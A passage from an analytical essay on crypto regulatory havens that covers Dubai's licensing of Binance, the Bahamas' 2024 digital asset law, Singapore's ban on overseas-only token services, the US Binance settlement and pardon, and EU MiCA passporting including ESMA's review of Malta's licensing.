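One of VARA's last conditions was that Zhao give up voting control of the Dubai company, according to unnamed people quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2024). Richard Teng, his successor, called the report "pure speculation", according to International Business Times' *Dubai Hands Full Operating License To Binance*. If the report is right, VARA had real bargaining power at the last stage, because Binance by then had staff, clients and two years of work in Dubai to lose. The licence may also reflect a higher tolerance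 for risk. *Inside Dubai’s risky bid to become the world’s crypto hub* (Schwartz, 2024) finds it striking that VARA licensed a firm that had faced charges in the United States and pressure to leave European countries. Matthew White, then VARA's chief executive, denied that Dubai was more willing to take risks and said its method of checking firms was different.

Abu Dhabi, the emirate next to Dubai, gave Binance further approvals in November 2022, and by 2026 the firm's main operating licence came from there.

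### Choosing a regulator within one country

A crypto firm that wants to move to the UAE can choose between several regulators. VARA covers most of Dubai, and the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) covers the DIFC. Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial district with its own regulator, has had a crypto framework since 2018 and licensed the American exchange Kraken in 2022, Pinsent Masons reports. The federal central bank and securities regulator also have roles, and Dubai's law supplements their rules, according to CMS's *New Framework for Virtual Assets in Dubai*.

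The right regulator depends partly on the business. Two issuers of US dollar-backed stablecoins have licences from Abu Dhabi, while several issuers of tokens tied to the dirham, the UAE's currency, have approval from the central bank, according to Chambers and Partners' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026). A hedge fund might prefer the DIFC, where English and Australian judges apply common law. But a firm can also compare how demanding the regulators are. NeosLegal (2026), a law firm that launched a public database of licences from all five regulators, lists "regulatory choice" among the reasons European founders are coming to the UAE.

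Ian Johnston, the DFSA's chief executive, told Schwartz that his agency did not compete with VARA because the business would be in Dubai anyway. But Tammer Qaddumi, a local venture capitalist, said the emirates did compete with each other, through cash rebates, office locations and licensing. Johnston also said the DFSA was "relaxing our conditions a bit" and accepting firms with no licence elsewhere. He attributed this to growing experience with the industry, though pressure from a rival might also lead a regulator to relax its conditions.

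Companies that did not need a crypto permit had the most choice. According to Bartenstein, more than 500 crypto companies were in the Dubai Multi Commodities Centre in late 2022, a free zone whose looser regulation had drawn scrutiny from the US Treasury. VARA's law applies there, so a company needs VARA's permission to run an exchange. A company that only trades its own tokens below the $250 million threshold does not need permission but can register voluntarily.

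### The grey list covers the whole federation

FATF lists whole countries, so when one emirate is lax, the others share the consequences. It put the UAE on its grey list in early 2022, around the time Dubai's crypto law took effect, and removed it about two years later. VARA's regime was too new to have caused the listing. Crypto firms had operated in the country for years before the listing, but the UAE's large conventional financial sector was exposed to the same risks.

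The grey listing does not seem to have deterred crypto firms. Bybit and Crypto.com, two large exchanges, announced moves to Dubai in March 2022, and Kraken decided to open an office in Abu Dhabi in April. The government had more to lose from the listing than the firms did, and VARA wrote in its 2023 regulations that the regime "should be fully FATF compliant". The listing probably helped shape the rules on money laundering, though it is hard to separate FATF's influence from that of FTX's collapse in the same period.

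VARA's requirements remained in place after the UAE left the list. According to Clyde & Co, when customers open an account, firms must identify them. Firms must also check transactions above 3,500 dirhams (about $950), with closer checks where the risk is higher.

### More than 60 firms by November 2026

The number of licensed firms grew slowly at first and then quickly. The table combines figures from Dubai Media Office's *Maktoum bin Mohammed approves the Financial Sector Strategy*, Arabian Business, WAM (2026), Khaleej Times' *Firms cannot outsource accountability, even to AI, says Dubai regulator* (2026) and Al Bayan's *7.43 تريليونات درهم تداولات الأصول الافتراضية بدبي خلال عام* (2026). Almost all of these figures originally came from VARA.

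| Date | Licensed firms | Customers | Trading volume | Assets under management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 14 | – | – | – |
| October 2025 | Over 40 | Over 3 million | Nearly 2.5 trillion dirhams since January | Over 9.6 billion dirhams |
| July 2026 | 50 | – | – | – |
| September 2026 | 57 | – | – | – |
| November 2026 | Over 60 | Over 4 million retail investors | 7.43 trillion dirhams in 12 months | 28 billion dirhams |

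The trading figure for 2026 equals about $2 trillion, but very little of that money stays in Dubai. Traders can buy and sell the same token many times a day, and an exchange can record trades in Dubai between people who have never been there. In October 2025 the government estimated that the sector contributed 2.2 billion dirhams to Dubai's economy. That is 0.5 percent of the economy and less than 0.1 percent of the trading volume. The government hopes to raise the sector's share of the economy to 3 percent.

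The customer count has a similar weakness. Dubai has only about four million inhabitants, so most of the investors probably live elsewhere. Their losses would fall mainly outside the emirate, as William Cary's theory of a race to the bottom assumes. VARA's rule about activities abroad should help them, but its effect depends on supervision, which the figures do not measure.

A licence count also doesn't show refusals, inspections or which licensed firms do little business. VARA was processing more than 250 applications in 2025, according to Arabian Business, so the low number of licences in the early years could reflect careful selection, a backlog or both. Critics told Schwartz that the process was too slow.

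### Is Dubai the haven that succeeded?

Dubai arguably did better than its predecessors. Malta lost nearly all its firms when it began to enforce its conditions, but firms kept coming to Dubai after it published stricter rules in 2023. Dubai also persuaded Binance to complete the licensing process, which the firm had abandoned in Malta and Singapore. No client lost money at FTX's Dubai company. VARA argues that clear rules give serious firms the confidence to invest, and the sector's growth there is consistent with that.

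*Hormuz*, a commentary by the crypto investment firm CoinShares, attributes part of Dubai's rise between 2021 and 2023 to China's crackdown, tighter policy in Singapore and growing hostility in Europe and the United States. Malta had courted crypto firms in 2018, when token prices were falling and firms had less reason to accept a strict licence. Dubai's better outcome may therefore be due as much to timing as to the design of its regime.

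How strongly VARA enforces its rules is harder to judge. In October 2024 it fined seven entities for operating without a licence and ordered them to stop. This shows that it would act against unlicensed entities, but punishing a famous licensee whose arrival the government has celebrated would be a much harder test. VARA publishes its concluded decisions but leaves judicial representatives to collect the fines, so a published fine may not have been paid.

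VARA had about 50 employees in 2024, which White compared to New York's financial regulator, presumably meaning only its crypto staff. VARA had licensed only a dozen or so firms, so it had a large staff per firm compared with the Bahamas. The number of firms has since more than quadrupled, and the same staff also had to handle hundreds of applications. White said VARA was hiring, but the number of new employees who inspect firms rather than process applications would matter more than the total.

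Nobody yet knows how customers would fare if a large exchange with a full VARA licence became insolvent, because FTX failed before it opened in Dubai. Ralf Glabischnig, the founder of a Dubai crypto network, welcomed the UAE's willingness to take risks and told Schwartz that he expected "a few more crashes".

The firms could also leave. After disruption in the Gulf in 2026, a crypto executive quoted by CoinShares said Dubai's expatriate economy was "fluid by design" because people were there to do business. Many of these firms had come because larger markets were closed or hostile to them, and an exchange that moved its staff to Dubai within a year could probably move them out as quickly.

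## The Bahamas and Singapore tighten their rules, 2022 to 2025

After the failures of 2022, the Bahamas wrote a longer law to keep attracting crypto firms, while Singapore ordered one group of firms to stop.

The Securities Commission of The Bahamas opened a consultation on a new version of the DARE Act in April 2023, five months after FTX collapsed. The public had about five weeks to comment, compared with one week in 2020. The authorities hoped the bill would become law by the end of June (The Block's *After criticism following FTX's collapse, the Bahamas proposes stricter crypto regulations*, 2023), but the act did not come into effect until 29 July 2024 (Charltons Quantum's *Bahamas Pioneers New Digital Asset Regulations*). The commission's announcement, *The Bahamas Introduces Transformative Digital Asset Legislation* (2024), called the act a "pacesetting move" that confirmed the country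 as a leader in the field.

The commission began reviewing the old act in April 2022, before FTX failed. CoinDesk's *The Bahamas 'Dares' Again 1.5 Years After FTX Collapse* is therefore only partly right to describe the new act as a promise made after the failure. But FTX made reform urgent, and the new act addresses many of the faults that the collapse exposed.

### Customers' tokens

The Bahamas' old act protected customers' assets only through general duties. The 2024 act requires custodians to keep clients' tokens at different blockchain addresses from their own, and in separate accounts in their internal records. If a custodian becomes insolvent, its creditors must have no claim on clients' tokens. Exchanges that hold customers' tokens have the same duties.

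A custodian must also hold enough of each type of token to meet its obligations to clients. If customers have deposited 1,000 bitcoins and the exchange has only 800, it has broken this rule, even if it owns other tokens worth far more than the missing 200 bitcoins. Bankman-Fried's argument that FTX had enough assets overall to repay everyone would therefore be no defence.

The act still lets a custodian lend or pledge a client's tokens if the client agrees beforehand. The custodian must first warn the client, in clear and non-technical language, that the client could lose everything. An exchange could put this warning in its sign-up process, where many people would accept it without reading it. The act requires "explicit" consent before a custodian pools clients' tokens in one account, but only "prior consent" before it lends them, although lending is more dangerous.

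The act's checks on custodians are less strict than the duties it gives them. A custodian must have an independent auditor review its systems and controls at least once a year, and must send clients a statement of their holdings every three months. FTX could have sent its customers such statements from the same database used to hide the shortfall. Stablecoin issuers must give the commission an auditor's report on their reserves every quarter. The act sets no equivalent test for exchanges, though the commission can add requirements by rule.

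### Controls and conflicts of interest

An exchange's systems and controls must be "adequate and appropriate for the scale and nature of its business". This spares small exchanges the expense of controls designed for large ones. But inspectors have no fixed standard to check against, and a small commission may have to argue with a much richer company about what is adequate.

The rule on trading records is more precise. An exchange records most trades only in its own database, not on a blockchain. FTX recorded Alameda's negative balance in such a database. Exchanges must now keep up-to-date records of these off-chain transactions and make them readily accessible to the commission, though an inspector would still have to know what to look for among millions of entries.

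Every registered firm must report its liquid capital (roughly, cash and assets it can sell quickly) each month. If that capital falls below 120 percent of the required amount, the firm must notify the commission within one business day. An exchange must also keep enough liquid assets of its own in the Bahamas to cover twelve months of operating expenses. Those assets could pay for an orderly closure, but they would have covered little of an $8 billion shortfall.

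Like the 2020 act, the new act leaves the amount of required capital to later rules. In March 2026 the commission still had unspecified "Financial Resources Rules" on its list of legislative work, though these may concern other kinds of firms.

The act also has a section on conflicts of interest, which the draft of the old act lacked. A registered firm needs the commission's approval to act as a market maker, which means constantly offering to buy and sell tokens. Read literally, this rule covers the exchange itself, so it might not have applied to Alameda, a separate company. But firms must also identify conflicts that arise from their relationships with others, and either avoid them or manage and disclose them. This broader duty would have given the commission clear grounds to ask what privileges FTX had granted Alameda.

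### Stablecoins and staking

The stablecoin rules respond more to the collapse of TerraUSD than to that of FTX. The act bans any stablecoin that tries to hold its value by expanding or shrinking the supply of tokens, as TerraUSD did. Issuers of other stablecoins must hold reserves worth at least as much as the coins in circulation, keep those reserves separate from their own property, and let holders redeem coins at face value, less ordinary fees.

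The reserves may include commodities and other crypto tokens, which is a weakness. They must cover the coins at all times, so an issuer that held bitcoin would have to add assets to the reserves whenever bitcoin's price fell. It would probably need those assets most when the whole market was falling and few people would lend to it.

Staking means locking up tokens for a period in return for a reward or interest. On many blockchains, staked tokens help validate transactions, and the owner can lose some if the validator misbehaves. A firm that offers staking must explain the lock-up period, rewards and penalties before a client joins. If it also holds the tokens, it must follow the custody rules. Because the definition includes interest, it might also cover some lenders similar to Hodlnaut, the Singapore firm that froze withdrawals in 2022. The money missing from FTX had not gone into staking,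 so these rules address a different risk.

### A small regulator with stronger powers

The commission can now hire outside specialists to inspect a firm at the firm's expense. This partly makes up for its small budget. It can also question people under oath and appoint someone to take control of a firm. It can freeze assets for up to five days on its own authority, which gives it time to go to court.

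Each wilfully false statement in a document filed with the commission can bring a $500,000 fine and ten years in prison. The act also protects people who report wrongdoing in good faith. Several FTX insiders knew about the transfers to Alameda long before the commission did. Legal protection might lead such insiders to speak earlier, though it would do less for those who had taken part in the fraud.

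### What has happened under the new act

The Bahamas appears to have had 32 registered crypto firms on 31 January 2026, eight of them exchanges, according to counts from a talk by Jerryse Rolle, the securities commission's manager of risk analytics (Rolle (2026), in *Securities Commission of The Bahamas Updates*). The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Register of Digital Asset Businesses* (2026) suggests that the country kept some appeal after FTX collapsed. As of 30 June 2026, the register included the trading platform Gate, the American crypto company Galaxy and two private banks.

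The same register raises doubts about how much of a presence some of these firms have in the country. At least four had no chief executive on record, although the act requires one. Two of the four belong to Bitfinex, a large exchange, and also had no compliance officer or money laundering reporting officer on record. A firm must tell the commission about such a vacancy immediately and propose a replacement within fourteen days, so these vacancies may have been recent. The register showed no sanctions against either Bitfinex company. One person was the compliance officer for three firms. The act lets firms outsource this role with the commission's approval, but doing so leaves less of each firm's management in the country.

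The largest penalty was a $221.5 million fine that the Securities Commission of The Bahamas imposed on a crypto firm in 2024, according to its *Enforcement Report* (2026). The firm was being wound up, and the commission agreed that clients should receive their money before it collected the fine. It did not name the firm, though FTX Digital Markets, then in liquidation, is the obvious candidate. Penalties under money-laundering rules made up all but about $1 million of the year's total, so most of this fine must have fallen under those rules. In 2025 the commission imposed only $142,650 in penalties across all the industries it supervises.

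The commission completed 92 examinations in 2025, up from 32 in 2022, though Rolle's figures cover every kind of firm it supervises. Her list of priorities for 2026 emphasised money laundering and the reporting of foreign account holders to tax authorities. It did not mention the custody of customers' assets, though inspectors may still be checking whether exchanges hold their customers' tokens. The Caribbean branch of FATF planned to evaluate the country in October 2026, which may explain these priorities. The commission issued new money-laundering rules for crypto firms late that month, according to RegAlert's *Never miss a publication from SCB*.

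The act lets the commission keep the fees that crypto firms pay. The commission consulted on a new fee schedule in August and September 2026 (Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Draft Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges (Fees) Rules, 2026* (2026)). The fees could pay for more specialists, but they also give the commission, like Dubai's regulator, a financial reason to want more firms.

### Singapore closes the overseas gap

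Singapore also strengthened its protections for customers at home. In July 2023 MAS set out planned segregation and custody requirements for crypto firms licensed under its payments law or still operating under the exemption (Mondaq's *MAS publishes two consultation papers and a consultation response*). Firms based in Singapore with customers only abroad had not needed a licence, and MAS took a different approach to them.

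Part 9 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2022 ended that arrangement on 30 June 2025. It applies to Singapore companies that provide token services abroad, and to individuals and partnerships that do so from a place of business in Singapore, according to Linklaters' *MAS Proposes A Regulatory Framework for Digital Token Service Providers* (2025). They now need a licence, which MAS says it "will generally not issue". The few firms that get one must have a compliance officer in Singapore and report major incidents within an hour, according to CNPLaw's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2022 and the Proposed Regulatory Framework*.

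MAS set out the scope of the requirement in a statement on 6 June 2025, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Clarifies Regulatory Regime For Digital Token Service Providers* (2025). It covers services for cryptocurrencies and for tokens that represent investments such as shares, but not for tokens used only to access a product or to vote on a project's decisions. A firm licensed to serve customers in Singapore may also serve customers abroad.

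MAS gave two reasons for generally refusing licences. It considers the risk of money laundering higher when a firm serves only foreigners, and it says it cannot supervise a firm effectively if the substance of its regulated activity is elsewhere. If the staff who approve transactions, the bank accounts and the customers are all abroad, an inspector may find little of use in the firm's Singapore office and files. According to Goh, MAS also worried that criminals would misuse such firms and damage Singapore's reputation.

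The argument about supervision is persuasive for a company that has only an address in Singapore. It is less convincing as a reason to treat firms with only foreign customers differently from firms that also have local ones. An exchange with a hundred local customers and a million foreign ones would be nearly as hard to supervise, yet the law lets it serve all of them once it has a domestic licence. MAS would presumably reply that it can examine the firm's real business in Singapore before granting that licence.

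### No time to adjust

MAS published its final position on 30 May 2025, one month before the rules took effect. Firms had asked for a transition period and for lighter requirements for some businesses, but MAS largely rejected both requests, according to CNPLaw. MAS told firms that served only foreigners to stop by 30 June.

The lack of a transition period was a sharp change from Singapore's open-ended exemption of 2020 and Malta's one-year grace period. It meant that no firm could keep advertising a Singapore address while it waited for a licensing decision. MAS could also justify refusing one more easily because it expected to reject almost every applicant, so a transition would only have postponed the closures.

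MAS said it had given notice since 14 February 2022 and had contacted firms that might be affected to discuss an orderly wind-down. Mondaq's *Key considerations for businesses in light of the commencement of Part 9*, written by lawyers, disputes that MAS's position had been so consistent. It notes that firms had asked MAS what "outside of Singapore" meant and whether it referred to where customers were. It argues that MAS's earlier answers were more ambiguous and perhaps even implied a different legal position. If this is right, a firm that had followed the consultations could still have been surprised in June 2025.

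### Where the firms went

MAS said it knew of only "a very small number" of providers that would have to stop. It gave no figure and did not name the providers or say where they would go. The estimate is also uncertain because these firms had never needed a licence, so MAS had no complete register of them.

The number of firms that had to stop also differs from the number that left Singapore. A company could end its regulated services but keep programmers or managers there, as Binance did after withdrawing its licence application. Another might move its staff abroad as a precaution even if Part 9 did not clearly apply to it.

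Dubai was a plausible destination for firms leaving Singapore, since its number of licensed firms was growing quickly in 2025. But it was attracting companies from many countries, and its totals do not show how many came from Singapore. They would also exclude firms that moved to Abu Dhabi or closed.

### Why the two countries responded differently

The Bahamas could not have copied Singapore without giving up most of its crypto industry, because it has too few people to support many exchanges that serve only residents. The Bahamian act therefore covers firms that serve foreign customers from the Bahamas and is meant to make them safer. Singapore could close off that business without losing much, because it had a large conventional financial sector and, by MAS's account, few firms of this kind.

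The two regulators also differed on how to supervise a business that operates mainly abroad, as FTX largely did. The Bahamas has responded with local reserves, access to trading records and the power to send in specialists at a firm's expense. These tools help if a firm's records are accurate or the commission is already suspicious. They would help less against an owner who lies about what happens in another country, so MAS's reasoning probably fits the FTX case better than the Bahamian reform.

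MAS's approach mainly protects Singapore, however. If an exchange leaves Singapore, keeps the same software and gets a licence from a weaker regulator, it can no longer benefit from Singapore's reputation, but its foreign customers gain nothing. If the Bahamas enforces its new rules, customers of an exchange there could be better off than customers of one that Singapore has refused to supervise.

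FTX's collapse cannot have been the only reason for Singapore's decision. MAS had recognised the overseas gap by 2020, and Parliament passed the act on 5 April 2022, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed regulatory approach, regulations, notices, and guidelines* (2024). That was a month before TerraUSD failed and seven months before FTX did. But MAS did not consult on the detailed rules until October 2024, so the failures may have influenced how strictly it chose to apply the law. The lawyers' complaint that MAS's earlier statements were more ambiguous is consistent with this, though MAS maintains that its policy never changed.

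## The large markets decide: EU passports and the US reversal, 2023 to 2026

When Singapore stopped supervising exchanges that served only foreigners, those customers had to rely on their own governments for protection. Few governments had managed to influence Binance. Japan had warned the exchange twice, and Singapore had made it block local users, but neither could change how it treated customers in other countries. The United States and the EU had far larger markets, and between 2023 and 2026 both used access to those markets to control firms based elsewhere.

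### The United States prosecutes Binance

On 21 November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to federal crimes, admitting that it had no effective anti-money-laundering programme, had not registered as a money transmitting business and had violated American sanctions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty the same day to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and resigned as chief executive.

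These charges applied regardless of where Binance had its legal home. It had to register because it served customers in the United States, where it had more customers than in any other country. In 2019 it announced that it would block Americans and opened a separate exchange for them, Binance.US, but then worked to keep its biggest American customers on the main site. Executives planned to help these customers open new accounts through offshore companies, and employees phoned to encourage them to submit information suggesting they were outside the United States.

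Binance broke US sanctions law because its software matched buyers with sellers without blocking trades between American and Iranian users. It had many users in both countries, so some were bound to trade with each other. Between January 2018 and May 2022 they made more than $898 million of these trades, and Binance had known this would happen.

Binance agreed to forfeit about $2.5 billion and pay a fine of about $1.8 billion, a total of $4.3 billion. The Justice Department agreed to credit about $1.8 billion towards parallel settlements with the CFTC and two Treasury offices, so the agencies' penalties partly overlap. Zhao paid a separate fine of $50 million, according to Bloomberg's *Binance to pay $4.3B in settlement as firm, CEO plead guilty* (2023). In 2024 a judge sentenced him to four months in prison.

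The penalty was about 2.7 times the $1.6 billion in profit that Binance had made from American users over five years. But Binance became the world's largest exchange in those years, and the settlement let it stay in business. Zhao once told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission", and commercially he may have been right.

The settlement also required monitors, independent outsiders who examine a company's records and controls and report to the government. The Justice Department's monitor had a three-year term. *Binance and CEO Guilty Pleas Result in $4 Billion Penalties* (Zagaris, 2023) refers to the five-year term of a second monitor, required by the Treasury. Binance had reportedly abandoned Malta in 2019 rather than open its records to the regulator there, but four years later it let American monitors examine its business.

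The United States had more power over Binance than Malta did because it could cut the company off from banks that deal in dollars, which no other country could replace. If Malta refused a licence, Binance could look for one elsewhere. Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, said that any institution "wherever located" had to follow American rules if it wanted the benefits of the American financial system. Zhao, a Canadian living in Dubai, went to Seattle to plead guilty.

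The Justice Department's case concerned money laundering and sanctions, not the shortfall in customers' assets that had ruined FTX's customers. A monitor who checks for laundering and sanctions violations has little reason to test whether an exchange holds the tokens it owes. The SEC's lawsuit against Binance, filed in June 2023, had alleged that the firm mixed customers' funds with those of companies Zhao controlled. Binance denied misusing customers' money, and the allegation never went to trial.

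### One licence for 27 countries

By contrast, the EU's crypto law, MiCA, has required firms since 30 December 2024 to get a licence before they serve customers in the EU. A firm applies to the regulator of one member state and, if it succeeds, can serve customers in all 27. This is called passporting.

Under MiCA, an exchange licensed by the Maltese regulator, the MFSA, can serve customers in France. The MFSA notifies the French regulator, which does not review the application again. A licence under Malta's 2018 law gave no such access, so MiCA made Malta's approval far more valuable without Malta having to change its standards.

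Existing firms could keep operating for up to 18 months while they applied for authorisation, according to CoinGeek's *EU regulator clarifies expectations ahead of MiCA deadline*. Member states could shorten this period, and Ireland limited it to a year. Walkers' *EU CryptoReg Roundup* (2026) reports that Ireland's central bank had authorised ten firms by the end of that transition. The last transitions, including Malta's, expired on 30 June 2026.

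This time Malta allowed no open-ended exemption. Five days before the deadline, the MFSA sent a letter, *VFA Licence and Transition to CASP under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Act* (2026), telling firms that had clients but no MiCA licence to stop accepting new clients and begin an orderly closure. A pending application protected only firms without clients.

Firms outside the EU may no longer seek customers there, though a narrow exception called reverse solicitation lets them serve clients who approach them unprompted. A licensed European firm also cannot hand its customers' tokens to an unlicensed foreign company for safekeeping, as CoinGeek explains. Under MiCA's common rules, a licensed firm that places customers' money with a payment company must move it to a bank or central bank by the end of the next business day.

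By 18 November 2026, regulators in 28 European countries had licensed 407 crypto firms, according to a private tracker cited in iProUP's *Europa moderniza su registro cripto*. Binance and Bitfinex were not on the list, though this does not mean that a regulator had refused them. Without authorisation they could not openly seek European customers, and Binance's Abu Dhabi licence and Bitfinex's registrations in the Bahamas did not count under MiCA.

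### Malta licenses quickly again

MiCA largely ended competition between member states over the rules themselves, so no EU government could attract an exchange with an easier definition of a token. But national regulators still decided applications, and some were faster or asked fewer questions than others. A firm that wanted access to the whole EU could therefore choose where to apply by comparing regulators.

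Malta became a popular choice and licensed the large exchanges OKX and Crypto.com, according to CoinGeek's *ECB backs centralized oversight of major crypto firms*. In June 2025 a senior regulatory official, speaking to Reuters, asked how such a small country could approve so many firms so quickly and still check them properly.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, had already begun reviewing how the MFSA had licensed one unnamed firm. It published the results on 10 July 2025. The MFSA fully met expectations for staff and resources, and largely met them for supervision after the licence. It only partially met them for the licensing decision itself, BusinessNow.mt reports.

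The MFSA had approved the firm while "material issues" remained unresolved, including parts of its business plan, possible conflicts of interest, technology risks and controls on money laundering. ESMA's reviewers wrote that "the overall authorisation process should have been more thorough" (CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process*). They also could not tell why the MFSA had not used the application to make the firm fix its main deficiencies before approving it (Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*).

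A regulator has the most power over a firm just before granting it a licence, when the firm badly wants approval and has no customers yet. Afterwards, the regulator can still order improvements, but suspending the licence could harm the firm's customers. By approving the firm early, the MFSA gave up much of this power.

The review indicates that the MFSA had enough people to do the work but approved a firm with known problems anyway. Its staff had grown from 230 in 2018 to 550, and ESMA praised its expertise. The Bahamas, by contrast, had too few people to inspect FTX properly. Malta's incentives may explain the approval better than its resources. Malta has about 0.1 percent of the EU's population, so nearly all the losses from a bad licence would fall on people elsewhere, while the jobs and fees would go to Malta.

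The MFSA may have moved quickly because it had been regulating crypto since 2018 under a law similar to MiCA, and so needed less time than regulators new to the industry. The review also covered only one firm, so it cannot show that Malta was careless with the others. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA peer review of CASP authorisation and supervision in Malta* (2025) notes that ESMA addressed its recommendations to every national authority then licensing crypto firms.

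The MFSA (2025) welcomed the results and said they supported Malta's position as a leading jurisdiction. Christopher Buttigieg, its head of supervision, promised to carry out all the recommendations by the end of September and told BusinessNow.mt that this would make Malta stronger "in attracting companies" as well as in supervising them. ESMA's criticism concerned the point at which recruiting a firm and examining it conflict, though Buttigieg may be right that careful firms prefer a respected regulator.

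### Who should supervise the biggest exchanges

On 15 September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian securities regulators called for ESMA to supervise major crypto firms directly. They said this was the only way to prevent "opportunistic choices between countries" (AMF, *The French, Austrian and Italian markets authorities call for a stronger European*, 2025). Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, president of the French regulator, the AMF, described a "race to the bottom" among regulators trying to attract crypto firms.

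The three regulators also warned that they might have to take precautionary measures against firms licensed elsewhere in the EU. CryptoSlate's *France moves to block crypto firms despite MiCA licenses* treats this as a threat to block such firms from France. Blocking them would have undermined the idea behind MiCA, since a passport that France could reject would no longer cover the whole EU market. It might also have reminded firms to compare more than how quickly they could get a licence.

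The regulators also complained about firms outside the EU. A licensed European broker could take an order from a customer in Vienna and carry it out on an exchange in a country with weaker rules. The customer then depended on the foreign exchange despite having dealt only with a European company. The regulators proposed that brokers use only exchanges that comply with MiCA or equivalent rules. Without this change, a haven could lose direct access to Europeans and still earn money from their trades.

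In December 2025 the European Commission went further than the three regulators and proposed that ESMA license and supervise all crypto firms in the EU. The European Central Bank supported the plan in April 2026. Malta opposed it and suggested that other countries were jealous of its success in attracting firms. This may be partly true, since France would also like to host exchanges, but those countries could still be right that their citizens are exposed to another regulator's mistakes.

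The EU's finance ministers agreed on a narrower version on 9 October 2026. ESMA would at first supervise only the most significant firms that operate across borders, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*. Eunews' *Financial markets* (2026) reports that Malta was one of a dozen countries that had demanded safeguards for national supervisors in the wider package, which also covers stock exchanges and investment funds. Austria and Italy were also among the dozen, although their regulators had asked for central supervision of major crypto firms.

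The Commission deplored the compromise, but its crypto provisions are close to what the three regulators had requested. Most small firms would stay with national authorities, while the exchanges with the most customers in other countries would move to ESMA. Which firms moved would depend largely on how the law defined "significant".

The change was not yet law in late 2026. Members of the European Parliament had proposed more than 1,900 amendments to the package, and Parliament's economic affairs committee planned to vote on 1 December, according to Mondaq's *MISP geht in die politische Verhandlungsphase*. Parliament and the finance ministers would then have to agree on a common text. Until that happens, the MFSA remains responsible for the exchanges it has licensed.

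### Washington changes sides

While the EU was closing its market to unlicensed firms, the United States was relaxing its treatment of crypto. The SEC had sued several exchanges for operating without registration. In 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the SEC dropped its cases against the American exchanges Coinbase and Kraken, and then against Binance. That October, Trump pardoned Zhao. The White House described his prosecution as part of the previous administration's war on cryptocurrency.

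The pardon did not cover the company or refund its penalty. It may still have weakened the deterrent for executives, because an owner who expects a friendlier president can treat a conviction as temporary. Trump's refusal to pardon Sam Bankman-Fried suggests that executives can't count on a pardon. But the United States had controlled Binance partly by threatening its founder personally, and that threat depends on the government's willingness to prosecute and punish.

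Congress passed one major crypto law, the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025. It created a federal regime for stablecoins used in payments. Issuers must back their coins with cash or other safe, liquid assets such as short-term government debt. This is stricter than the Bahamian law of 2024, which lets reserves include commodities and other crypto tokens. A foreign issuer can offer coins to Americans only if the Treasury finds that its home country's rules are comparable, so a haven that wants to host such issuers has to consider American standards when it writes its law.

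The larger bill, the CLARITY Act, failed. It would have divided oversight of tokens between the SEC and the CFTC and set rules for exchanges and custody. The House passed it by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025. On 15 September 2026 it received 49 of the 60 votes it needed to proceed in the Senate, according to MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation*. Democratic negotiators said they had blocked it because it did not resolve ethical questions about Trump's crypto wealth, according to finanzen.net's *Krypto-Gesetz CLARITY Act gescheitert*.

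The agencies have promised to act without the bill. In August 2026 the SEC proposed exemptions from registration and a safe harbour for tokens, which would protect issuers from enforcement if they meet certain conditions. Christopher Giancarlo, a former CFTC chairman, was glad that the overcomplicated bill had failed and thinks the agencies already have the powers they need. But SEC chairman Paul Atkins had argued in August that only a statute would last, since a later administration can withdraw an agency's rules.

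Political support had become less certain by December 2026. MeriTalk reported that Elizabeth Warren, a senator sceptical of crypto, was expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee in the next Congress. A firm that moved to the United States because of the new policy would therefore rely on rules that might not survive the next presidential election.

### Would clear American rules have stopped FTX?

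The industry's argument for the CLARITY Act relied heavily on FTX. Coinbase chief executive Brian Armstrong blamed the SEC for failing to provide clear rules and said 95 percent of trading had gone offshore as a result. Kraken co-founder Jesse Powell said American lawmakers and regulators had driven the business abroad. On this view, FTX would have been in the United States under proper supervision if Congress had acted sooner.

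Lee Reiners, a lecturing fellow at Duke University, argues the reverse in *The Crypto Industry Wants America to Become the Bahamas* (2026). He points out that the Bahamas had what the industry was asking for, a special crypto law with a single regulator, and that FTX went there because of it. He says the SEC's chairmen in Trump's first term and under Joe Biden had stated clearly that most tokens were securities. In his view, firms understood this but did not want to change a profitable business with serious conflicts of interest.

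Reiners also argues that American law was about to repeat the Bahamian mistake of giving crypto oversight to a weak regulator. The CFTC had about 640 staff and had requested a budget of roughly $400 million, compared with 5,000 staff and $2 billion at the SEC. The CFTC's inspector general had warned that the request did not appear to include money for regulating crypto. The agency's Chicago office, which had led cases against Binance and FTX, reportedly had no enforcement lawyers left.

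Reiners is persuasive about why FTX moved. Bankman-Fried praised the Bahamian DARE Act when he arrived and later lobbied for a similar American bill. The act's history also supports Reiners's claim that clear rules do little without inspectors who can enforce them.

His account of American law is less convincing. A statement about most tokens still left each exchange to guess which of its own tokens were securities. Castro and Kim (2026), in *Pass the framework, test the restrictions*, make a better case for a statute than the industry does with its claims about FTX. They argue that a company gains little from knowing how the law classifies its token if it cannot tell which licence, custodian or trading venue it needs. They also want rules on segregation of customer assets, conflicts of interest and capital, which would have constrained FTX.

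What happened to FTX's American companies partly supports the industry's case. FTX US had only state licences, and its shortfall suggests a gap in the law that Congress could fill. LedgerX's customers were safe under CFTC supervision, which weakens Reiners's case against the agency. But LedgerX was a small business, and under the bill the CFTC would have to supervise a much larger industry.

The comparison with the Bahamas also leaves out who would bear the losses. FTX's customers could not vote in the Bahamas, but if an exchange supervised by the CFTC failed, many of its victims would be American voters who would complain to Congress. This gives the United States a stronger reason to supervise exchanges properly, though industry lobbying could outweigh it until something goes wrong. Reiners was right to ask where the inspectors would come from, and the question also applies to the rules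 the agencies are now writing without Congress.

### What was left for the smaller havens

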